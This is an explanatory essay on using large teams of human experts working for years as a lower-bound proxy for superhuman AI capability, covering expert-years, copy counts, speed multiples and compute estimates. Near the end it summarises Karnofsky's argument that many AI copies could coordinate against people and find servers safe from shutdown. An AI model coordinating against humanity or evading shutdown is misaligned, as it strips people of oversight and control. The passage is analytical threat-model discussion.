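# Using large expert teams with years to work as a proxy for superhuman AI capability

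## What the expert-team comparison is and where it came from

The expert-team comparison is a method of estimating what an artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people could do. Someone using it asks what ten thousand of the world's best experts could achieve on a problem in ten years, then treats the answer as the least that the AI could achieve on it. Writers on AI have applied this kind of reasoning to medical research and to the danger from a hostile system, imagining teams that range from a university research group to a country of fifty million geniuses.

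The argument for "the least" assumes a program that can do the work of one good expert in some field. Its owner can run ten thousand instances at once, and so has the labour of ten thousand experts. If each instance also works ten times as fast as a person, the group does ten years of human work in one year. The program does not need any ideas that no human could have had. If it did have such ideas, it would do better than the team, and the estimate would be too low.

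Every step can be disputed, though. One instance may match an expert in most of a job but fail at a small part that the rest depends on. Ten thousand instances may work together less well than ten thousand people, and an AI that thinks fast still has to wait for a cell culture to grow. If any step fails, the AI may achieve less than the team, so the estimate is no longer a minimum.

### Why people serve as the stand-in

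AI models already outperform experts at some kinds of work, and evaluators can measure their performance there. Nobody can yet measure a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at nearly everything, because nobody has built one. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what may follow human-level AI, describes two ways to reduce the uncertainty. One is to extrapolate from present systems and trends, though the eventual system may look very different from the extrapolation. The other is to start from a mathematical model of an ideal agent called AIXI, which does as well as any agent can, on average, across all the tasks that a computer could in principle simulate. No computer can run AIXI, and real systems can only approach it.

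The ideal agent, AIXI, does provide firm limits, for instance on how little data any intelligent system could learn from. But nearly everything a policymaker would want to know concerns capabilities between those limits and those of present systems. For example, AIXI and benchmark trends are not enough to determine whether some future system could design a vaccine in a month.

Governments and companies have often set large groups of experts to work on hard problems, and historians know roughly how many people took part, how long they needed and what resulted. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, relied on this kind of evidence in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on the benefits that powerful AI might bring. He wrote that predicting what such an AI could do in a few years is hard and speculative, but that there is some concreteness in asking "what could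 humans do unaided in the next 100 years?" To answer that, one can look at what the twentieth century accomplished, extrapolate from the first two decades of the twenty-first, or ask what ten more inventions on the scale of the gene-editing tool CRISPR would bring. Amodei did not claim much rigour for the resulting forecasts and expected them to be wrong in the details.

Asking about expert teams instead of AI makes the forecasting problem smaller but doesn't remove it. People have experience with ten thousand engineers working for ten years, but the next hundred years of biology haven't happened yet, so Amodei's question still requires a forecast, about biologists rather than AI. That is probably an improvement, since people know a good deal about how biologists make discoveries. The comparison helps less as the imagined team becomes larger and works longer than any real one, and there is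 hardly any evidence about what a billion experts could do in a thousand years.

### Expert-years, copies and speed

In this comparison, a *lower bound* is the least an AI could achieve if the comparison's premises hold. An *expert-year* is the work one human expert does in one year, or about 2,000 hours. Ten thousand experts working for ten years therefore supply 100,000 expert-years, or about 200 million hours.

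A *copy* is one running instance of an AI model. Copying differs from hiring in more than price. As Genewein and colleagues point out, an operator can duplicate an AI's memory along with its code, so that a new copy starts with everything the original has learned, and the operator can halt and resume copies as the work requires. A human specialist takes decades to train, and the next one has to start from the beginning. The *speed multiple* is how many times faster than a human expert one copy does the same work. If copies keep the same hours as people, then:

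expert-years supplied = number of copies × speed multiple × calendar years

Within a single calendar year, 100,000 expert-years can come from 100,000 copies at human speed, 10,000 copies at ten times human speed, or 1,000 copies at a hundred times human speed. The results may differ, depending on whether the work is parallel or serial. *Parallel work* can be split among many people and done at once, such as checking a million lines of code for errors. In *serial work*, each step must wait for the one before, as when a proof needs a lemma that no one has found yet. Copies at human speed each have only one year to think, however many there are, while a copy at a hundred times human speed has the equivalent of a century.

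The researcher Katja Grace compared speed with group size in her reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* (2014), using the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one. Grace thought that, in general, a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well, because the group has to divide the task and spend effort on communication. She allowed one possible exception, that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but noted that a single fast mind could also try different approaches at different times. If she is right, an estimate that gives only the total of expert-years omits an important detail, which is how much of that total comes from speed.

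Amodei's essay applies the distinction to biology. He holds that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the field's progress. Many of these, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. This is a large part of why he guesses that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could bring 100 years of progress in one year, because some discoveries do depend on others, and experiments take time and researchers must repeat them.

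### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Grace's notes were a guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), including its chapter on the ways a mind could exceed ours. Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that interact. It does best at tasks that split into parts, and adding members or organising them better improves it. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, though it need not be faster at the tasks they can do. Bostrom explains this form by analogy with the difference between humans and other animals.

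In the expert-team comparison, the size of the team stands for the number of copies of an AI system, and the years the team has to work stand for the system's speed, since a fast system can do years of thinking in less calendar time. The comparison doesn't cover better-than-human quality of thought, because every member of the imagined team is human, however gifted.

Corporations show what large numbers of people can and cannot do. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, observes that a company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, which no individual could. But no company, however large, can write an operating system in a minute. The site also suggests that ten thousand average physicists, given the task of inventing general relativity before Einstein had, would probably fail. Nobody can test this, but it suggests that the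 comparison is weakest where success depends on exceptional individual ability. For that reason, an estimator should imagine a team of the best people and not merely a large one.

Leaving out quality makes the estimate low. That is fine for a lower bound, but the bound may be far below the true value. Bostrom wrote in his answer to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) that machine minds may have better architectures and learning algorithms than brains. He thought these "qualitative" advantages, though harder to predict, might matter even more than processing power and memory. If so, the comparison leaves out the larger part of the difference.

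The comparison is informative only if the imagined team has limited time and limited technology. Bostrom argues that the three forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly, but that each could eventually create the others, so all three can indirectly carry out the same tasks. By this reasoning, a team of experts with unlimited time would also cover quality, because it could first build a mind of higher quality and hand it the problem. Genewein and colleagues note that people could reach a superintelligent level on any task in this way. If the comparison allows this, the question of what the team could do becomes the question of what the AI could do.

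### From Vinge to Google DeepMind

The doubt about quality is older than most uses of the comparison. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) called a mind that only thinks faster than ours "weakly" superhuman. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence rested on this weak model, and that the strong kind was a better guide to what would follow.

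Bostrom's view of groups changed. In the late 1990s, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and he excluded companies and the scientific community. He granted that they can do things no individual can, but argued that in many fields they perform much worse than a single brain, and that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". His 2014 book allowed for a collective form of superintelligence, but only in systems far more powerful than existing human groups. A team of ten thousand experts meets neither standard, though it can still represent some of what a superintelligence could do.

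The comparison reached a wide audience in June 2016, when the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris gave the talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* He imagined a machine no smarter than a team of Stanford or MIT researchers that does 20,000 years of their work in a week. Harris's argument depended only on the machine's speed. In the 2022 Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky emphasised the number of AIs instead, arguing that AIs no smarter than people would endanger civilisation if several hundred million copies of them worked together.

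The AI researcher Richard Ngo then defined superintelligence by a number of people and a length of time. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), he wrote that by superintelligence he typically meant a system that beats all eight billion humans working together for a year. In October 2024, Amodei's essay on benefits summarized powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He used the same picture to discuss danger in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), which imagines a national security adviser assessing the sudden appearance of such a country, with 50 million inhabitants. The Google DeepMind report of June 2026 set its standard for superintelligence as reliably outperforming tens of thousands of coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years.

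### Defining a superintelligence and estimating what a system could do

These writers use their teams in two different ways. Ngo and Genewein and colleagues use them to define a superintelligence as a system that outperforms the team. Nobody can learn from this definition whether a given machine is a superintelligence, or when one will exist. A system qualifies whether it beats the experts through speed, greater numbers, or ideas that none of them would ever have had.

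Harris, Karnofsky and Amodei reason in the other direction. They start from properties they assume a system has, chiefly the skill of one copy, the number of copies and their speed. They then work out, more or less explicitly, what group of human experts the system would equal, and ask what those experts could do. Their conclusions can be false, because the copies may be fewer or slower than estimated, or unable to do an essential part of the task, so each of these assumptions needs evidence. The name "expert-team comparison" belongs to this estimating use, because it is the only one in which anyone infers what a system could do from what people could do.

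Defining superintelligence as a system that outperforms ten thousand experts over ten years provides no evidence about when anyone will build one, though readers can easily mistake the definition for an estimate. That evidence would have to come from the machine itself: how well one copy does the work in question, how many copies the company can run, and how fast they are. A company that expects to build superintelligence within two years may also use the word for something weaker, such as a system that beats individual experts one at a time. In that case, even if its prediction is right, it doesn't follow that the company will soon be able to do whatever ten thousand experts could do in a decade.

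## How to state the team, the time and the task

Two people who disagree about what ten thousand experts could achieve in ten years may simply be imagining different teams. An estimator has to settle which experts are on the team, how many there are, how skilled they are, how well they work together and how long they have. The estimator also has to settle which task or tasks they work on, which year's technology they may use, what money, equipment and laboratories they have, and how likely success must be before the team counts as able to succeed.

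### One task under different choices

A large task needs a team with a mix of specialists. Suppose the task is to produce a safe and effective vaccine against a newly discovered virus. Ten virologists could probably propose a design. Ten thousand people could test hundreds of designs side by side, run the clinical trials and build a factory, but only if they have the right skills. A team of only virologists would have to learn manufacturing from scratch, and a team of excellent factory engineers might never find a design that works.

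Coordination matters most when time is short. Ten thousand strangers might need six months to work out who does what, which is half of a one-year project but only a twentieth of a ten-year one. In a month, even a perfectly organised team could do little more than test candidate vaccines in animals, because nobody can learn that quickly whether a vaccine still protects people two years later. A team with ten years could follow its volunteers long enough to find out.

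The date of the technology also changes the answer. In 2010 no regulator had authorised a vaccine based on messenger RNA, a kind that developers can adapt quickly once they know a virus's genetic sequence. A team limited to the technology of 2010 would probably need longer than one with the methods of 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous AI capabilities, uses a fixed date. To decide whether a model reaches the "High" level of biological or chemical risk, OpenAI compares what novices could do with the model's help to what they could do with the tools of 2021. If the baseline moved forward every year, it would come to include earlier AI models, and each new model might add only a little to it even as the total help grew large.

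A team without a laboratory can deliver only a design on paper, and one that has a laboratory but no permission to test on people can make a vaccine but not learn whether it works. An estimator can also fix a budget instead of a number of people. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become more cost-effective than AI at a task. Its example was a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which each further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. A budget makes people and AI easy to compare because it can cover computing, experiments and wages. But it combines what the AI can do with what it costs, and someone asking whether an AI could make the vaccine at all needs to separate the two.

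If the team must make vaccines against fifty viruses at once, it has only two hundred people for each. So an AI that matches the team on any one vaccine might not match it on all fifty at once.

Finally, the team might have a one-in-ten chance of producing a working vaccine within two years and a nine-in-ten chance within ten. Whether it "could" do the job in two years depends on how likely the estimator thinks success must be for the word to apply. OpenAI's threshold is similarly ambiguous. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that it is unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them.

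*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), a proposed ladder of AI levels, has a numerical standard. At the top level, superintelligence, the AI must beat groups of experts who attempt the same tasks with the same infrastructure and price limits. For each family of tasks, the evaluator calculates

margin = (average quality of the AI's work − average quality of the experts' work) ÷ (σ ÷ √N)

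where N is the number of tasks and σ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference in quality. A margin of 2 or more gives about 95% confidence that the AI's lead is not due to chance.

However, the AI's lead can be small even when we are confident that it exists. With 100 tasks, the margin reaches 2 once the average lead is a fifth of σ. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the AI could then be better on average but still lose to the experts on about 42 of the 100 tasks.

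### The wording in *From AGI to ASI*

Genewein and colleagues give the most exact published description of such a team, in a remark on their definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI). The table compares it with the standard in Richard Ngo's post on defining AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that performs at human level on most tasks).

| Choice | Genewein and colleagues | *Clarifying and predicting AGI* |
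|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Tens of thousands | Eight billion |
| Skill | Expert level | Everyone alive |
| Coordination | Good | They work together |
| Time | Ten years | One year |
| Technology | That of 2010 | Not stated |
| Money and laboratories | Not stated | Not stated |
| Tasks | One problem at a time, from virtually any field | Most cognitive tasks |
| Standard of success | The AI reliably does better, in a tenth of the time or less | The AI does better |

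Genewein and colleagues start the team with the technology of 2010 because people become more capable as their tools and education improve, so a standard based on human performance would otherwise keep rising. They also judge that tens of thousands of experts starting from that technology could not build an ASI within ten years, so the team cannot hand the problem to one.

That is probably right. The whole world started from the same technology and had not built an ASI by 2020. But the world's researchers were not one well-coordinated team with a single goal, so this history only partly supports the claim. The rule must also cover what the experts know. The paper limits the team to the "cultural artifacts" of 2010, such as its textbooks. Experts recruited today would remember how to build a large language model, which would give them a large head start, so the team's members must know only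 what experts knew in 2010.

The early date also lowers the standard. A team of the same size with the AI tools of 2026 could do far more than the team of 2010, so a system might pass the test and still perform worse than present-day experts. The test still works as a lower bound on the system's capability, though a more cautious one, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know whether people could still keep up with the system.

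A footnote defines a "collective" as the best that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve, through either its best individual or a group of the optimal size. This matters because large groups sometimes do worse than small ones. Ten thousand mathematicians trying to write one proof together might get in each other's way, but under this definition they can leave the work to the best three, so adding people never makes the team weaker. The group in the footnote is also drawn from the entire human population, which would include the most gifted physicist alive, whereas the remark requires only people of expert level. If a problem depends on one exceptional mind, an estimator should say which kind of group they mean.

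The AI must also be ten times as fast, measured by how soon it finishes rather than how fast it thinks. If a vaccine trial has to follow volunteers for three years, no system can finish it within one, however intelligent. The AI must perform better on "virtually all" tasks, which leaves room for such exceptions.

The *Timelines Forecast* from AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, makes the same point about speed when it defines a "superhuman coder". The AI must finish tasks in a thirtieth of the time that the company's best engineer would need, though it need not think or write thirty times as fast. The definition also specifies the AI's side of the comparison, which Genewein and colleagues mostly leave open. The company must be able to run thirty times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. Together, these agents would do at least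 900 times the work of its engineering staff. The definition covers only the coding involved in AI research, not deciding what to research, but a company could check much of it against its own records without having to imagine a decade of work.

Nobody could check the DeepMind standard in that way. Genewein and colleagues concede that it would lead to "completely impractical benchmarks", because it would take so long and require so much human work. Even a much smaller test, *ASI-Bench* (2026), a set of 60 research tasks for AI systems, took more than 40 experts over 31,000 hours to build, or about 15 expert-years. A single attempt at one problem by twenty thousand people over ten years would take 200,000 expert-years, roughly 13,000 times as much, and the team would have to work without any knowledge it had gained since 2010.

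The authors also considered defining an ASI as a system whose performance would be virtually unchanged by adding a large group of people to it. They rejected this definition because it sets a higher bar, perhaps a much higher one. They also thought it could lead readers to conclude wrongly that people would be obsolete, even though people would still have to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile.

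Shorter versions lose much of this precision. In their own summary, Genewein and colleagues describe an ASI as outperforming thousands of experts who work for years, but they leave out the date, the single problem and the tenfold speed. James Pethokoukis quotes only this version in his commentary *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence* (2026). It could mean 2,000 experts working for two years, which is 4,000 expert-years, or 20,000 working for ten, which is 50 times as much. It also gives no date, so the team may use present-day AI.

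Other writers define superhuman capability without using a team. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines a superintelligence as an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

### Ngo's time-limited experts

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo compares AI with human experts who have a limited time, t, for each task. A system that outperforms the majority of these experts at most kinds of cognitive work is a *t-AGI*. A one-minute AGI would have to beat them at tasks such as answering questions about a short text, a one-day AGI at reviewing scientific papers, and a one-month AGI at founding a company or writing a new operating system. A *(t,n)-AGI* beats any group of n people who work together for time t. Ngo defines superintelligence as a system that beats all of humanity working for a year, which makes it a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI.

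Ngo confirmed in the comments that the time limit applies only to the people, and that the AI can take any amount of time. An AI could therefore meet his standard while taking fifty years over each task. He doubted this would matter much, because he expected that an AI able to do a task at all could almost always do it with a negligible share of the world's computing power.

All of humanity working for one year supplies eight billion person-years, 40,000 times as many as twenty thousand experts working for ten, but has only a tenth of the time. Ngo thought that a year was nearly always enough. Some projects, such as the proof of Fermat's last theorem, take much longer, but he held that such projects can almost always be split into parts that people can do without understanding the whole. If he is right, humanity is much the stronger team. But if some problems need one person to think for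 seven years, only the experts would have time to solve them.

A commenter objected that eight billion people could not in practice collaborate on anything. The rule in the DeepMind footnote would resolve this objection, because the best-sized group within the eight billion could do the work.

A more serious objection in the comments was that an AI able to do every existing profession, but unable to learn a new one, would still fall short of people. A person can gain a new ability by training as a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch, though either takes more than a year.

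The researcher Steven Byrnes gave an example from his own work on a new type of lidar, which measures distance with lasers. After a month or two of puzzling over the design, he had built up concepts specific to that device that let him say at once what a proposed change would do to it. Ngo replied that his framework covers this case, because spending a month on new lidar research is a one-month task and so takes a one-month AGI. He thought it would be unfair to test an AI only on questions that one expert had just spent a month studying.

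Byrnes then pointed out that summarising a 10,000-page book is also a month's work for a person. He thought AI might soon be able to summarise the book, but that language models would never be able to do new lidar research without new algorithms. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, though he expected it to master them closer together in time than people would otherwise think.

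Ngo's reply works for a month of research, because the learning is part of the task. The objection is stronger against a comparison that lasts ten years, because by the end many members of the team would be experts in subjects that did not exist when they started. Finding that an AI matches today's experts on a day's work does not show that it could keep up with them over the decade.

### The inference in five premises

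Let H(n, T, R) be the set of tasks that n experts can do in time T with resources R, for some fixed standard of success. Let A be the set of tasks that a group of AI copies can do by the same standard. The expert-team comparison is then the following argument about some task x:

1. Each copy does the relevant work at least as well as an expert on the team, including whatever the expert would learn along the way.
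2. There are enough copies, and they are fast enough, to supply the team's labour in the time available.
3. The copies coordinate no worse than the experts.
4. The copies have at least the resources R.
5. The human team could do the task, so x belongs to H(n, T, R).
6. Therefore the AI could do the task, so x belongs to A.

Premises 1 to 4 together imply that A contains all of H(n, T, R). Premise 5 is that the task is in H, so the conclusion follows.

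"Enough copies" has to mean more than an equal number of expert-years. If c copies run at speed multiple s for Y calendar years, two conditions must hold:

c × s × Y ≥ n × T  and  s × Y ≥ T

The first condition requires the copies to do at least as much total work as the team. The second requires each copy to have at least as much thinking time as each team member, which is necessary for work that must be done in sequence. If the team is ten thousand experts working for ten years, a thousand copies at a hundred times human speed could meet both conditions within one year, if a fast copy can fill several people's roles one after another without losing efficiency. A hundred thousand copies at human speed would meet only the first condition in that year.

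The other premises can fail in different ways. In the vaccine example, suppose the copies match experts at everything except judging whether a side effect is serious. Every copy then has the same weakness, so running more of them does not help, and A includes no task that depends on that judgement. Genewein and colleagues allow for such gaps, writing that an AI's abilities may be uneven compared with a person's. Finding out whether present systems match experts requires measurement.

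If the copies coordinate badly, ten thousand of them may achieve only what a thousand experts would. The argument may still work for a smaller team, but the estimator has to say how much smaller. If the copies have no laboratory, A may include the design of the vaccine but not the vaccine itself. They may also lack time, because thinking faster does not shorten a clinical trial.

Premise 5 is about people, and it can be false even if every assumption about the AI is true. Perhaps no team could make this vaccine in ten years. Then A still contains everything in H, but the vaccine is not in H, so the comparison doesn't show whether the AI could make it.

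If a premise is false, the estimate is no longer a lower bound, but the AI may still succeed. For example, an AI with too few copies might finish the vaccine anyway because it had an idea that no expert would have had. Even small doubts about the premises add up. Someone who is 90% sure of each of the five premises, with independent doubts about each, should be only about 59% sure that all five are true, which is much less certainty than the phrase "at least" suggests.

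### When the conclusion is true by definition

If a writer defines a superintelligence as any system that can do everything in H(n, T, R) and more, then it is true by definition that a superintelligence could do whatever the team could. The claim would be true even if nobody ever built such a system, and it doesn't depend on any of the premises about skill, numbers, coordination or resources.

The definition saves no work, because to apply it to a real machine the writer would still have to either hold the contest with the team, which is impractical, or establish premises 1 to 4.

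*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, defines a superintelligence as a system that outperforms collective human expertise. It would be circular to infer from this definition that a superintelligence could match a large team of experts. But the essay also offers a "bare baseline" for imagining one: many AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at a hundred times human speed and coordinating extremely well. A reader can infer from this description, without circularity, that the group could do what a large team of experts could do with the same resources. That inference is only as good as the description, which is an assumption about a future system.

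Genewein and colleagues avoid this circular reasoning. They write that nobody can say today whether an ASI would cure all kinds of diseases or unlock fusion power, and their definition does not settle it. An ASI could almost certainly build a working fusion power station if tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology could have built one by 2020, because the definition requires it to outperform them at virtually everything. If the experts could not have built one, the definition does not determine whether an ASI could.

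## How to convert computing power into expert-years

The comparison requires that an AI's owner can run enough copies, at a high enough speed, to match the team's labour. Two formulas give the amount of labour:

copies = available computing power ÷ computing power one copy needs

expert-years per calendar year = copies × speed multiple × relative hours

*Relative hours* are the hours a copy works in a year divided by the 2,000 that a human expert works. The figure is 1 for a copy that works human hours and about 4.4 for a copy that never stops, since a year has 8,760 hours.

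Suppose a company wants to match 10,000 experts working for ten years, or 100,000 expert-years, and can run a million copies of an AI model at ten times human speed. If the copies work human hours, they supply 10 million expert-years per calendar year and reach 100,000 in just under four days. If they work around the clock, they need about 20 hours.

These times assume that the company can split the work among a million copies, which is rarely possible for a ten-year project. The count is still worth doing first, because an owner with too few copies can't supply the team's labour however it schedules the work.

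### Where the inputs come from

AI companies seldom publish how many chips they use, so the research organisation Epoch AI estimates the numbers from power capacity, financial filings and data about individual data centres. It counts in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. For Google DeepMind, the median is 1.58 million and the range is 1.0 to 2.5 million.

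The amount of computing power available to run copies depends on whether we count one company's or the world's, and on whether we include what is used for research and training. The five leading developers together had about 6 million H100-equivalents, while the world had more than 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. An estimate for one company may therefore be less than an eighth of an estimate for the world. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for inference, which means running finished models. It could move the other half from research and training to running copies, but it would then have to stop developing its next model.

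Chips are also sometimes idle. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assumes that inference chips in service work at 40–70% of capacity, and that only 10–30% of all AI chips in China are running at a given moment. It calls this the most important choice in the calculation, and a contested one.

The best public measurements of the computing power that one copy of a model needs come from a benchmark that replays the work of coding agents and counts how many agents a system can serve at once. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes the benchmark, which runs an open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, at three speeds. Forkast reports that Nvidia's GB300 system served 91,507 agents per megawatt at the slowest speed, 20 tokens per second (a token is a word or part of one). At that rate, a million copies would need about 11 megawatts, under 1% of the 1.9 gigawatts that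 OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

That figure is optimistic. It counts only the power the chips draw, excluding cooling, networking and other processors. Running a million copies on the older H200 chips would take roughly 20 times as much power, and a larger model would need more on either chip.

### From tokens to a speed multiple

Converting tokens per second into a speed multiple requires an estimate of how many tokens an hour of expert work takes. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, a rough calculation about GPT-5, estimates this in two ways. The first starts from the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or about 8 per second. The second starts from software tasks that METR timed people doing. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, so it would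 have to produce between 28 and 280 tokens per second to keep up with that person.

A copy producing 20 tokens per second is more than twice as fast as a person by the first measure, but may be as little as a fourteenth as fast by the second. The second is the better guide because the speed multiple measures finished work, and a model may produce a lot of text before reaching a short answer. But it comes from one model and one kind of task. At the benchmark's top speed of 180 tokens per second, a copy that used tokens as GPT-5 did would work at between 0.6 and 6.5 times human speed, so the example's multiple of ten is somewhat high for such a copy.

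An operator can make copies faster by running fewer of them on the same chips, but this reduces their total output. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, calculates this tradeoff for 1,000 hypothetical specialised chips running a very large model. They could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. Each copy in the second arrangement is 30 times as fast, but there are 440 times fewer copies, so total output falls about 15-fold. Multiplying the higher number of copies by the higher speed would overstate the output of even the first arrangement by a factor of 30.

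Dean forecast that in early 2027 the leading company would choose something in between, running about 300,000 copies at 20 times human thinking speed. This multiple compares tokens with human thought, as Epoch AI's first measure does, so it may overstate how quickly the copies finish work.

The hours are the easiest input to estimate. Chips can run day and night, which gives relative hours of 4.4. This is a maximum, because a copy isn't working while it waits for a person's answer or another copy's result.

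### One company's workforce

Epoch AI's calculation covers all of these steps for OpenAI in autumn 2025. The company had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, enough for roughly 10^25 arithmetic operations per day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which implies between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, Epoch AI multiplied ChatGPT's 4 billion daily messages by 4,000 tokens each and added a quarter for other uses, which gives 20 trillion. Its median estimate was 19 trillion tokens a day.

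Dividing 19 trillion tokens a day by the 240,000 tokens in a human workday gives about 80 million workers. Dividing instead by the number of tokens GPT-5 would need to do a day's worth of METR's tasks gives 2.4 million to 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two estimates and got a median of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million.

The calculation divides a full day's tokens by those of an eight-hour day, so it already includes work done at night, and multiplying the result by 4.4 would count those hours twice. The digital workers also work weekends and holidays, so seven million of them working eight hours every day supply about 10 million expert-years a year, the same as the million copies in the example. By count alone, OpenAI could have supplied the 100,000 expert-years in about four days. Across Epoch AI's range, the time runs from two hours to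 two months.

This applies only to tasks that GPT-5 could do, and ten years of work by 10,000 experts would include a great deal that it couldn't. Epoch AI also cautions that its figure does not mean OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees.

Two other methods give lower numbers. Milkweed estimates in *Compute as People* that an H100 does an hour of expert labour in half an hour, again on tasks that models already solve. At that rate, OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents would do the work of about 2.9 million people working eight-hour days, which is well within Epoch AI's range.

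Some older estimates divide a company's computing power by that of a human brain. Taking the brain at 10^15 operations per second, Epoch AI gets about 100,000 workers for OpenAI this way. It describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its figures imply a difference of about 70 times. Part of that difference arises because the brain in this calculation runs for 24 hours a day, while the digital worker in Epoch AI's own estimate runs for eight. On equal hours the difference is still large, at about 20-fold. There is no strong reason to expect a language model to need as many operations as a brain for the same work.

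The choice of model matters about as much. In October 2026, Li and Bye estimated in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. The number of copies and the skill of each copy have to come from the same model, because billions of copies can't match a team of experts if the cheaper model can't do an expert's work.

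### Speeds taken from circuits and neurons

Harris bases his figure of 20,000 years of work in a week on the premise that electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones (quoted in Davey, 2016, *Sam Harris TED Talk*), not on any measurement of an AI doing a task. A million weeks is about 19,200 years, so his arithmetic is right, with some rounding up. If anything, the figure is low, because it assumes the human researchers work around the clock. At 2,000 hours a year, they would need 84,000 years to match the machine's week.

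But a circuit that switches a million times faster than a neuron does not necessarily think a million times faster, since one step of thought might take many more switches than neural spikes. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), allows for this. Transistors switch billions of times per second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times per second, so at one billion switches per second the ratio is ten million. Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that it takes 1,000 transistor operations in sequence to do the work of one neural spike, which leaves a machine 10,000 times as fast as a person. With that multiple, Harris's week would yield about 190 years of work instead of 20,000.

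The allowance of 1,000 covers the information a spike carries, not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares write that there is no consensus on how much computation that takes, though they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand steps in series. They also say their argument is about what is physically possible, not a prediction of what a full simulation of a neuron would require.

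The argument is fairly persuasive as a claim about what is possible, but it is a poor source for the speed multiple of any system a company might run soon. Dean's forecast for 2027 is 500 times lower, because a language model has to fetch its parameters from memory for every token, and memory speed limits it long before transistor speed does. Putting 10,000 into the formula assumes a mind of a different design, which nobody has built.

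### Karnofsky's hundreds of millions

Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people. His argument starts with training, which takes far more computing power than running a copy of the model, so whoever trains the first human-level system will have the hardware to run a great many copies. In a footnote on Cold Takes, Karnofsky assumed 10^30 operations to train the system and 10^14 operations per second to run it. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years of running time. The computing power used for training could run roughly 300 million copies for a year, which Karnofsky compares to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

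Karnofsky assumed both inputs, choosing values to fit an early arrival of transformative AI, around 2036. His figure for the computing power needed to run each copy is a tenth of the central estimate in his source, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report on when such AI might arrive. Using that central estimate and changing nothing else would cut the number of copies to about 30 million. Karnofsky notes that using the report's central values throughout would instead raise the number, because they imply a later and larger training run.

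Karnofsky concluded that numbers alone could be enough, and he expected the population to grow into the billions as the AIs earned money and rented more hardware. The division supports only part of this, because it gives only the number of copies, assuming each can do whatever a remote worker can do. He assumes that the copies coordinate against people, and he argues separately, and more speculatively, that they could find servers safe from shutdown.

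His 300 million copies also run at human speed. Working for a year without breaks, they would supply about 1.4 billion expert-years, 14,000 times the amount in the example. But if the team's ten years of work had to happen in sequence, the copies would still need more than two years to finish it, even working day and night.

### How fast the supply grows

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the AI "population" that current trends could support grows 25-fold per year. They multiply the annual growth in computing power for inference, about 2.5-fold, by the annual growth in the work each unit of it can do at a fixed level of ability, about 10-fold. Adding a further factor of three for improvements made after a model's initial training would raise the estimate to 75-fold per year.

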